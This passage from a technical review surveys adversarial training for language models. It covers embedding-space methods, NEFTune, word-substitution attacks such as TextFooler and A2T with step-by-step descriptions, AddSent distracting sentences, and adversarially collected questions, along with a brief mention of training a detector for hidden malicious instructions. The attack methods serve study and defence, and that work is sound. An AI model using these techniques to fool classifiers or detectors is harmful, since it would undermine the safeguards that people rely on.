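| BGE-M3 | 90.5% | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
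| RoBERTa | 90.8% | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| DeBERTa | 92.4% | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The gains from PGD and FreeLB tend to shrink as the base model improves, and both methods make DeBERTa perform worse. Much of FreeLB's drop on DeBERTa comes from one dataset, MRPC, where accuracy fell by 1.5 points. TAVAT doesn't follow this pattern of shrinking gains.

None of the 48 comparisons behind this table shows a difference of two standard deviations. (For SciTail this assumes 2,126 test items, which fits the reported accuracies. The list of datasets gives 1,304, apparently because it swaps the test and validation sets.) But FreeLB and TAVAT each raised accuracy in 13 of 16 cases, and PGD did so in 7. The cases are not independent, because the models share test sets, but FreeLB and TAVAT seem more likely to help slightly than not at all. On two sets of commonsense questions, RoBERTa gained at most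 0.9 points from any of the three methods, which is well within what chance could produce.

Wang and Lin ran PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT with a software library's default settings, whereas Zhu and colleagues had tuned FreeLB for each task. Tuning might have improved Wang and Lin's results, but it would also have required more computation, and training RoBERTa already took 4 to 10 times as long as usual with PGD and 2 to 3 times as long with FreeLB.

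The methods were very weak defences. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. On SST2, BERT's accuracy under this attack fell to 6.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.7% after PGD training, 8.6% after FreeLB and 10.7% after TAVAT. With PGD training, BERT classified 39 more sentences correctly than with ordinary fine-tuning. That difference is 2.3 standard deviations, so it may well be real, but the classifier still failed on over 90% of the attacked sentences. On MR, PGD training made DeBERTa easier to fool, lowering its accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 5.4%.

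Zhu and colleagues argued that an attacker who can perturb embeddings is strictly stronger than one limited to text, because embeddings can change in ways that no text allows. This is true only if both attackers can move the embeddings equally far. Swapping a word for a synonym changes its embedding by a fixed amount, which may be much larger than the small perturbations allowed in training. A model can therefore be stable under every perturbation within the training limit and still fail when someone replaces "great" with "terrific".

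Making the model less certain worked better against TextFooler. One method in the benchmark, TTSO, divides the network's output scores by 10 during training, which makes its probabilities less extreme. BERT's accuracy under attack rose to 41.6%, with no loss of clean accuracy and about 10% more training time. But TextFooler uses the model's probabilities to choose its substitutions, and Wang and Lin did not adapt the attack to this defence.

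### Removing the attack

FreeLB's first pass already uses random noise, so an obvious experiment is to leave out the attack steps. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) proposes R3F, which removes them from SMART. R3F keeps the penalty on output changes but uses random noise instead of searching for the worst perturbation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, one R3F update takes as much as four forward passes, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning and six for FreeLB or SMART with a single attack step.

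The paper reports that R3F matched or exceeded FreeLB and SMART on many tasks. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) cites this result for the stronger claim that R3F outperforms both, and therefore leaves FreeLB and SMART out of its own comparison. Even the original, weaker claim suggests that most of the benefit of FreeLB and SMART does not depend on choosing the perturbation adversarially.

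*Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) also prefers random noise, arguing that it resembles the imperfections of real data more closely than adversarial noise does. But research on adversarial versions has continued. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), for example, proposes random adversarial training for extracting information from biomedical text.

In the 2016 film-review experiment, by contrast, random noise was much less effective than adversarial perturbations. The perturbations in that experiment were also applied to unlabelled reviews, and the language model had been trained on far less text.

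### Random noise in instruction tuning

Most of the models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Instruction tuning trains a text-generating model on examples of requests and good answers. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added random noise to the embeddings during this training. Because no attack is used to compute the noise, the method needs no extra forward or backward passes.

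Each coordinate of the noise is a random number between −1 and 1 multiplied by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of coordinates per token, and α sets the strength. With α = 5, 100 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per token, no coordinate can change by more than 0.008. The Euclidean norm of all the noise is about α/√3, or 2.9 in this example, however long the text is. Jain and colleagues checked 5,200 training texts and found that noise at the strengths they used never moved a token's embedding closer to a different token's embedding than to its own, so the words remained identifiable.

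Their main measure was the AlpacaEval win rate, the share of 805 requests for which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. The table shows results for LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, after training on four instruction datasets.

| Instruction data | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Answer length in characters, ordinary | Answer length in characters, NEFTune |
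|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The 35-point gain on Alpaca is very large, but the answers also became nearly three times as long, and both people and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers. The gain fell to 14 points when ChatGPT replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Jain and colleagues had also chosen the noise strength by its AlpacaEval score with ChatGPT as the judge, which favours NEFTune somewhat.

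The NEFTune paper tried to separate length from quality using the older LLaMA-1 model, which had a win rate of 32.4% when trained without noise and 62.0% with it. Asking the model trained without noise for a "long and comprehensive" response raised its win rate to 48.0%, over half of the gain, even though those answers averaged only 621 characters compared with 1,058 for NEFTune. Preventing that model from stopping early produced answers of 1,111 characters but a win rate of only 38.6%. This second control is harsh because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer will probably add padding. Neither control shows how well a model trained without noise would do if it naturally wrote answers as long as NEFTune's.

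Jain and colleagues themselves judged 140 pairs of answers in random order. They preferred NEFTune in 88 cases and the ordinary model in 30, with 22 ties. Leaving out ties, NEFTune's win rate was 74.6%, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged pairs of the same kind. The preference was therefore not limited to GPT-4, though GPT-4 exaggerated it, and the human judges had an interest in the outcome.

The gain did not extend to four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, where scores stayed about the same. NEFTune is therefore not evidence that noise improves a large model's clean accuracy. It does seem to reduce overfitting to the style of the instruction data. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training examples but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and it copied less of the wording of the training answers.

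Jain and colleagues also compared random with adversarial noise on LLaMA-1 7B trained on Evol-Instruct. With ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate was 62.3% for ordinary training, 63.5% for FreeLB (adversarial noise) with tuned settings, and 67.5% for NEFTune (random noise). On 805 requests, NEFTune's lead is about 2.2 standard deviations over ordinary training and 1.7 over FreeLB, while FreeLB's lead over ordinary training is only 0.5. The judge's preference for long answers affects this comparison too, so it can't establish that random noise produces better answers, but it gives no reason to spend extra computation on the attack.

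## Training on reviews with words replaced: two studies that disagree

Embedding-space methods train on vectors that need not match any real words, but a more literal version of the 2013 proposal adds readable altered texts to the training data, usually reviews in which an attack has replaced some words with near-synonyms. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, reported that their version, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 93.97% to 94.49%. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, tested A2T on the same dataset and found a drop from 93.49% to 92.59%. Neither change seems to be due to chance in which reviews were used for testing. The replacement words may have changed the reviews' meaning more often in the second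 study, but neither team checked this.

### How a word-substitution attack works

TextFooler, A2T and similar attacks go through the text one word at a time:

1. Rank the words by how much the classifier depends on them. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and list possible replacements, such as the words with the nearest embeddings.
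3. Discard replacements that are a different part of speech or not similar enough to the original word. Also discard those that change the whole sentence too much, as judged by a separate network that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Keep the remaining replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most.
5. Stop if the classifier's answer is now wrong. Otherwise move on to the next word in the ranking.

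Similarity here usually means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Ordinary embeddings place "good" close to "bad", so attackers tend to use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

The search is greedy because there are too many combinations to try them all. A text of m words with n possible replacements for each has (n + 1)^m versions, since each word can also stay as it is. A 20-word review with 20 replacements per word has 21^20 versions, or about 3 × 10^26. The greedy search tries at most 400 of them, but it can miss replacements that work only together.

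*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared two search methods by attacking BERT on MR, the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. With TextFooler's limits on similarity, the greedy search fooled BERT 91.1% of the time, using 77 queries to the model on average. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best versions found so far, succeeded 95.0% of the time but needed 3,226 queries.

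### When a synonym changes the correct label

Suppose a classifier gives "A riveting film from start to finish" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The attack ranks "riveting" first and considers three replacements, with these invented scores:

| Replacement | Similarity to "riveting" | Probability of "positive" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 0.92 | 0.81 | positive |
| compelling | 0.84 | 0.63 | positive |
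| baffling | 0.58 | 0.18 | negative |

If the attack accepts any similarity above 0.5, it chooses "baffling". The classifier now answers "negative" and the attack counts as a success, even though "negative" is the correct label for the new sentence. With a minimum similarity of 0.8, the attack has to use "compelling" instead and go on to the next word. If replacing "film" with "movie" then lowers the probability to 0.47, the classifier has made a mistake, because "A compelling movie from start to finish" is still praise.

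Adversarial training copies the original sentence's label, "positive", to whichever sentence the attack produces. That label is correct for "compelling movie" but wrong for "baffling film", and wrong labels in the training data are called label noise. The loss is 1.71 on the mislabeled sentence and 0.05 on the original, so the mislabeled sentence will usually change the weights much more. A model that learns to treat "baffling" as praise will then misread real complaints.

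The search makes such mistakes more likely because it keeps the replacement that affects the classifier most, and if the classifier is good, that will often be the word that really changes the sentiment. Random replacements would not have this bias. Yoo and Qi suggest that this is why RoBERTa, the more accurate model, looked easier to fool than BERT in one of their experiments. The attack may have been changing the correct label, and RoBERTa's predictions may have changed with it more often than BERT's.

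### How often the meaning survives

Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each example on whether the changes preserved the original text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4, the rating for "agree". In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

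These ratings don't measure what share of the labels are false, because a review can lose its meaning and keep its sentiment. TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", where "motorbike" is absurd but neither praise nor complaint. Other replacements clearly affect the label. In one negative review, the attack changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT switched to "positive" with a probability of 99.8%, which is hard to call an error. BERT made the same switch when "passable date film" became "presentable date film", and that is much easier to call an error.

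Morris and colleagues then looked for minimum similarity scores that people would accept. TextFooler had allowed replacements with a word similarity as low as 0.5, but average ratings of about 4 required at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences. They also added the grammar checker as a third filter. With all three filters, the attack success rate on BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, so much of BERT's apparent weakness to synonyms had depended on replacements that were not really synonyms.

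They also retrained BERT on MR with each kind of example added to the original reviews. On average over five seeds, the loosely filtered examples lowered clean accuracy slightly and the strictly filtered ones raised it slightly. This fits the label-noise account, but the two sets also differed in size. The loose attack produced 7,382 examples and the strict one only 825, so the strict examples could be expected to do less harm even if their labels were just as noisy.

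Neither set made the model measurably harder to fool. The 2018 study of the genetic attack also got no robustness from adversarial training, whereas TextFooler's developers reported a gain. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied a lot between random seeds, and even between passes through the data. This variation may explain why the studies disagree.

### A2T: attacking a fifth of the training set

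Yoo and Qi wanted an attack fast enough to repeat during training. TextFooler runs an extra forward pass for every word it ranks. Their attack, A2T, ranks all the words after a single forward and backward pass, by adding up the absolute values of the loss gradient over each word's embedding. It also uses a smaller network to compare sentences. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

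A2T picks each replacement from the 20 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding table and may replace at most 10% of a text. It requires a similarity of at least 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences. Yoo and Qi based these limits on the work of Morris and colleagues, but the limits are looser than people's ratings had supported. Yoo and Qi did not ask people to rate A2T's examples.

Training starts with one ordinary pass through the data, followed by three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, the algorithm attacks training texts in random order until the number of successful adversarial examples reaches 20% of the training set's size. It then adds them to the original texts, giving every example equal weight. The algorithm generates new examples for each pass but not for each batch, a compromise like Szegedy et al.'s pool.

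A variant called A2T-MLM takes its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context. These replacements tend to be grammatical, but they may not be synonyms of the original words. For example, "superb" and "dreadful" both fit in "The acting was ___".

Yoo and Qi also tried two ordinary forms of data augmentation, adding about as many examples. SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps, without trying to fool the classifier. Back-translation translates a text into German and back. The table gives BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB, MR, Yelp (reviews of businesses) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). Yoo and Qi trained each version with three seeds.

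| Training of BERT | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| A2T | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |
| A2T-MLM | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% | 87.87% |
| SSMBA | 93.94% | 85.33% | 96.28% | 90.23% |
| Back-translation | 93.97% | 85.65% | 96.46% | 90.57% |

On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, BERT made about 130 fewer errors with A2T than with ordinary training, and it also made about 130 fewer on Yelp's 38,000. Each difference is about 2.5 standard deviations, so the gains are probably real. The changes on MR and SNLI are well within what chance would produce. RoBERTa's accuracy moved in the same direction as BERT's on every dataset, but always by less than two standard deviations.

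Training with A2T-MLM led to 230 more errors on IMDB (four standard deviations) and 242 more on SNLI (five). SSMBA is a rough noise control for this variant, because it also uses a language model to fill in words but doesn't choose them to fool the classifier. It did no measurable harm on any of the four datasets. The damage therefore seems to come from selecting the most effective replacements, as the label-noise account predicts, although the two methods differ in other ways too. Yoo and Qi ran no similar control for plain A2T, such as training on randomly chosen counter-fitted synonyms, so it is unclear whether its gains required an attack.

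Out-of-distribution accuracy was less consistent. In Yoo and Qi's tests, A2T improved it in six of eight cases, but the largest change was a loss. For BERT trained on MR and tested on Yelp, A2T lowered accuracy from 90.60% to 88.45%. The largest gain, from 88.31% to 89.24%, was for BERT trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB.

### The opposite result in 2022

Altinisik and colleagues compared A2T with other input-space methods, embedding-space methods and ordinary augmentation. BERT-Attack is another attack that takes its replacements from a masked language model. For embedding-space PGD, they trained on the ordinary loss plus the loss on embeddings perturbed in three steps. A second embedding-space method instead penalised changes in the model's output. They trained on IMDB or MR and tested out of distribution on Yelp. The table gives the IMDB results, and its fourth column shows the average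 success rate of four word-substitution attacks.

| Training of BERT on IMDB | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on Yelp | Attack success | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 63.8% | 79 |
| SSMBA | 93.49% | 91.17% | 61.0% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 91.50% | 41.6% | 211 |
| A2T | 92.59% | 89.97% | 59.5% | 1,600 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70% | 89.15% | 49.2% | 1,494 |
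| BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 90.04% | 52.6% | 1,495 |
| Embedding-space, output penalty | 93.24% | 92.09% | 71.4% | 163 |
| Embedding-space PGD | 93.80% | 92.11% | 66.2% | 158 |

The model trained with A2T made about 225 more errors on the 25,000 test reviews than the model trained ordinarily. That difference is 3.8 standard deviations, too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the choice of reviews. The model trained with embedding-space PGD made about 78 fewer errors than the ordinary model, which is 1.4 standard deviations and not good evidence of a gain. Altinisik and colleagues did not report repeated runs, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

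The results for MR point the same way but carry less weight, because the test set has only about 1,000 sentences.

| Training of BERT on MR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on Yelp | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 87.06% | 62.0% |
| SSMBA | 85.24% | 87.72% | 60.3% |
| Back-translation | 84.96% | 87.77% | 56.5% |
| A2T | 83.58% | 83.62% | 56.1% |
| Embedding-space, output penalty | 86.49% | 81.80% | 61.5% |
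| Embedding-space PGD | 86.59% | 88.16% | 60.5% |

On clean examples, A2T makes about 18 more errors than ordinary training (one standard deviation), and PGD makes about 14 fewer (0.8). The differences on Yelp are much larger. If Altinisik and colleagues used the whole Yelp test set, PGD's gains of 0.9 and 1.1 points are both more than four standard deviations, and so are A2T's losses of 1.3 and 3.4 points. These calculations leave out variation between seeds, which could be large when a model trained on single sentences has to classify longer reviews. The other embedding-space method gained accuracy on MR but lost more than five points on Yelp, so perturbing embeddings did not reliably help out of distribution either.

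Compared with ordinary training, A2T took 20 times as long and PGD took twice as long. A2T spends most of its time searching for adversarial examples. At 6 seconds per review, attacking 4,000 IMDB reviews before each of three passes takes 20 hours.

Altinisik and colleagues found that two ordinary data augmentation methods, SSMBA and back-translation, gave clean accuracy equal to or slightly below that of ordinary training on both datasets. They call the accuracies comparable earlier in the paper, yet conclude that ordinary augmentation improves both generalisation and robustness. Only the Yelp results could support the claim about generalisation. Augmentation added about 0.7 points there for models trained on MR and almost nothing for models trained on IMDB.

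They also conclude that input-space adversarial training makes models more robust than ordinary augmentation does. But back-translation, a form of ordinary augmentation, had the lowest attack success rate in the table on IMDB, at 41.6%, and was within half a point of the lowest on MR. It also took about an eighth of A2T's training time on IMDB.

They wrongly claim to be the first to report that perturbing embeddings improves generalisation in language models, since Miyato and colleagues had reported it in 2016. The PGD result is also hard to interpret because the perturbations were so small, with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.003, compared with 0.15 to 0.6 in the main FreeLB experiments, and because the study had no control with random noise. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used much larger perturbations in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*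 and found that embedding-space PGD lowered BERT-base's clean accuracy on IMDB from 91.21% to 90.43%, a drop of nearly three standard deviations.

### Why did A2T help in one study and harm in the other?

Both teams fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and MR for four passes, and Altinisik and colleagues used the settings published for each attack. The models may differ in size. Altinisik and colleagues mention BERT-small in their limitations, but some of their tables label the model with a B, which normally means BERT-base. A clean accuracy of 93.49% would also be surprisingly high for a much smaller model.

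The attack success rates are a better clue. The table shows how often four attacks fooled BERT in each study after ordinary training. BAE takes its replacement words from a masked language model, and PSO takes them from a dictionary that breaks words into units of meaning.

| Attack on ordinary BERT | IMDB, 2021 | IMDB, 2022 | MR, 2021 | MR, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 80.6% | 91.6% | 82.1% |
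| BAE | 60.5% | 68.8% | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| PSO | 43.8% | 46.4% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| A2T | 42.9% | 59.5% | 20.9% | 33.8% |

The first three attacks did better in one study or the other with no clear pattern. A2T's success rate was 17 points higher on IMDB and 13 points higher on MR in the 2022 study. The 2022 version of A2T may have accepted looser replacements, despite the published settings. That seems more likely than the 2022 model being easier to fool, which should have helped the other attacks too. Looser replacements would put more false labels into training, which would lower clean accuracy.

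Two other results fit this explanation. In 2021, plain A2T reached a clean accuracy 1.4 points higher than A2T-MLM on IMDB, which Yoo and Qi attributed to better synonyms, but in 2022 the difference between them was within chance. Training with A2T also cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 42.9% to 12.7% in 2021, but only from 59.5% to 51.1% in 2022, which fits because a model has trouble learning a consistent rule from examples with contradictory labels. However, a fault in the 2022 training could produce the same pattern, and only a comparison of the altered texts would show which explanation is right.

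Altinisik and colleagues blame label noise for the lower accuracy of all three input-space methods. They argue that replacements found by a quick search among nearby words don't always preserve the meaning, so the original label may no longer apply. They didn't measure how often this happened.

*Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports a third result for IMDB. Adding attacked reviews to the training set changed BERT-base's clean accuracy from 91.2% to 91.4% on IMDB and from 92.4% to 92.2% on SST-2, and neither change is distinguishable from zero.

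Zhu, Gu and colleagues also ran a more extreme test on SST-2, training a model only on successfully attacked sentences. It classified nearly all of its training sentences correctly but only about 15% of ordinary test sentences. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had learned something close to the reverse of the correct rule. When they restored the last word the attack had changed in each sentence, test accuracy returned to about 93%, because restoring that word moves the sentence back to the side of the decision boundary that matches its label.

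They interpret this geometrically, arguing that training examples harm accuracy once they cross the boundary. Label noise could also contribute, since the last replacement, which changes the classifier's answer, may often change the actual sentiment too. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it does show that when a classifier trains only on altered text, one word per sentence can determine whether its accuracy holds up or collapses.

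### Harder to fool, or familiar with the word list?

In the 2021 study, A2T's effect on robustness depended on the attack and the dataset. A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT trained on IMDB from 85.0% to 66.0%. On MR the rate hardly changed (91.6% to 90.6%), and on Yelp it rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. In the 2022 study, A2T raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 80.6% to 86.5%.

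Zhu, Liu and colleagues warn that even the gains can mislead. Many attacks draw replacements from the same lists, so a model trained on one attack's output has already seen the words another attack will use. For that reason, they excluded methods that train on such output from their main comparison. When they added TextFooler's examples to their own embedding-space training on SST-2, BERT's robust accuracy against TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5%.

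Shared word lists don't fully explain why other attacks succeed less often after A2T training. PSO takes its replacements from a different source than A2T, yet its success rate on IMDB after A2T training fell from 43.8% to 16.5% in the 2021 study and from 46.4% to 35.3% in the 2022 study.

### Language models as the writers

Researchers increasingly use language models to write the altered text. These models can rewrite a whole sentence, so the result should be more fluent than one produced by replacing words separately. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several language models together to fool other language models that classify text without task-specific training. It counts a rewritten sentence as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning. Synonym attacks must meet the same requirement, but a change in meaning can be harder to notice in a fluent rewrite than in a phrase like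 "sappy motorbike".

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) applies the idea to a detector of instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. A language model rewrites each hidden instruction three times in each of seven styles, which gives up to 21 versions. The prompt tells the model to preserve the attacker's goal, and if a rewrite doesn't, its label of "malicious" may be wrong. The rest of the document stays unchanged and keeps the label "benign". The model generates all the rewrites before the detector is fine-tuned, so they do not adapt to the detector's weaknesses as it learns. In that respect the method is closer to data augmentation than to the 2013 proposal.

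*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested several kinds of adversarial training on models that score texts, including those that reorder search results. Training on paraphrases improved robustness only weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes reduced it. Other kinds often improved both robustness and ordinary performance, but training against gradient-based attacks did not reliably protect the models when an attacker inserted extra content into a text.

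Training on attacked text can still lower clean accuracy substantially. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained classifiers of toxic comments on three parts ordinary text to one part attacked text. On the Jigsaw dataset, clean accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points for BERT, from 94.9%, and by 10.9 points for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements, the same training raised accuracy on attacked text by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa, more than any other defence tested there. On Jigsaw, switching off two of the model's attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) protected it at least as well and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

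## Adversarial questions and human-written attacks as training data

Researchers have trained models on adversarial text that goes beyond small edits, including passages with an added sentence and new questions that people wrote while watching which ones a model got wrong. A model trained on passages with a distracting sentence at the end learned to resist that attack, but failed again when the sentence came at the start and contained different fake answers. In a randomised comparison, training on questions written to fool a model gave better results on other adversarial questions, but usually worse results than ordinary questions on everything else. In a small experiment with twenty rounds of collection, where researchers retrained the model after every round, the adversarial data worked better.

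### Building a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer SQuAD questions, where the answer is always a phrase in a given Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang reversed the idea of a synonym attack. They added a sentence that shares many words with the question but is about something else, and the attack succeeded if the model missed the difference. Their main attack, AddSent, has four steps:

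1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. In this case it is "Central Park".
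3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the statement separately and three others discard bad versions. Try each remaining version at the end of the paragraph, and keep the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the failures were answers taken from the added sentence. A simpler version of the attack, which adds one of the approved sentences at random without querying the model, lowered the average to 46.6, so about three quarters of the drop required no search for a particular model's weaknesses.

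The added sentence almost never changed the correct answer. People's F1 score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that could be read as answering the question. The attack therefore probably produces far fewer false labels than loose word replacement.

### What the retrained model had learned

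Jia and Liang then trained one of the models, BiDAF, on the ordinary SQuAD data plus a copy of each example with a distracting sentence added. They used only the first three steps of the attack, because paying people to correct a sentence for every training example would have cost too much. They generated the sentences once, without querying the model, as in ordinary data augmentation. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 questions.

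| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The modified attack puts the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. Training with distractors recovered 87% of the F1 lost to the original attack, but only 12% of that lost to the modified one. The drop of 0.7 on ordinary paragraphs could easily be due to chance with 1,000 questions.

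Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Both shortcuts worked on the training data because the distractor always came last and the whole training set used the same 26 fake answers. A model that recognises "Jeff Dean" as a fake answer can reject it without comparing the sentence with the question, which is the intended solution. Training doesn't favour that solution if an easier rule lowers the loss just as well. The ImageNet networks that read labels from one-step perturbations had learned a similar shortcut.

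The model can't have completely ignored the last sentence of each paragraph, because some real answers are there and its ordinary F1 hardly changed. It probably combined clues, including the awkward grammar of the uncorrected sentences.

The modified attack changed two things at once, so it doesn't show which shortcut mattered more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a model trained on AddSent examples did badly when the distractor could appear anywhere in the paragraph, even when nothing else changed. Training on more varied distractors, which made up 20% of the data, significantly improved the model on all the adversarial test sets in the study. Those sets all used the same general kind of distractor, though, so the improvement might not extend to a different attack.

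Embedding-space training gives a smaller gain than training on distractors, but the gain can't come from memorising distractors because the model sees none during training. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that this method raised RoBERTa-base's F1 on AddSent by about 5%. Adding distractors to the training data had doubled BiDAF's score on AddSent, but most of that gain disappeared when the attack changed.

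### Paying people to fool a model

People can write far more varied attacks than 50 grammatical rules can generate. In adversarial data collection, a crowdworker writes a question, sees the model's answer immediately, and earns a bonus if that answer is wrong. The simplest way to judge such data is to compare it with questions that similar workers write without a model. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison in a randomised experiment.

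They randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model. All three groups worked from the openings of the same 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and workers wrote five questions on each passage they were given. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five doubled their pay. The study cost about $50,000 and took seven months.

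Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions from the BERT and no-model groups. The first contains the questions that fooled BERT. The second has the same number of questions for each passage, drawn at random from all those the BERT group wrote, whether or not they fooled the model. The third has the same number from the workers who saw no model. The next table shows how often RoBERTa-large gave exactly the correct answer after training on each set, averaged over ten runs. The last two rows are also averaged over several test sets.

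| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
| Ordinary questions from the study | 67.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| Three earlier adversarial sets | 32.8% | 33.5% | 24.3% |
| Twelve other question sets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on adversarial questions made the model more accurate on adversarial questions, including those in other researchers' collections. It made the model less accurate on ordinary questions and on most of the twelve other test sets, which cover subjects from biomedicine to news.

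DROP was the clearest exception among the twelve datasets. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on all the attempts to fool BERT, and 24.4% after training on ordinary questions. The people who wrote DROP's questions had also worked against a model, and many of the questions require arithmetic. Without DROP, the average lead from training on ordinary questions rather than all the attempts grows from 1.3 to 2.6 points.

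Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 questions on which they had originally trained BERT. RoBERTa scored 73.5% on held-out questions from the same source without any addition and between 72.6% and 73.0% with one, so the adversarial questions did not raise clean accuracy. Its average on the twelve other evaluation sets was 46.6% with the original questions alone. This rose to 47.7% with ordinary questions added and to 47.0% with all the attempts to fool BERT added, but fell to 42.2% with only the successful attempts added.

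### Why successful attacks can be worse training data

Wrong answer keys could be part of the reason that questions the model got wrong taught it less than a random sample of attempts. Suppose that 5% of the questions have a wrong key and the model misses 30% of the others. A wrong key nearly always makes the model look fooled, so every 100 questions include about 5 fooling questions with wrong keys and 28.5 with right ones. Keeping only the fooling questions therefore raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 15%. Automatic word replacement can have the same selection effect. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all the work of careless writers, which would have removed many wrong keys but not all of them. They did not measure how many remained in each set.

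Selection also changed what the questions were about. The held-out part of each BERT set has 1,130 questions. Among the ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers learned not to ask for them. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model fewer examples of kinds of questions that ordinary users often ask.

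The workers also wrote more questions that needed numerical reasoning when they were trying to fool BERT. Kaushik and colleagues classified 100 questions from each set and found 18 of this kind among all the attempts to fool BERT and 7 among the ordinary questions. One worker, for example, asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". The extra numerical questions may explain the improvement on DROP. Adversarial collection therefore directs training towards the model's known weaknesses, which improves accuracy on test sets with many questions of those kinds and can lower it on other test sets.

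### Three rounds against stronger models

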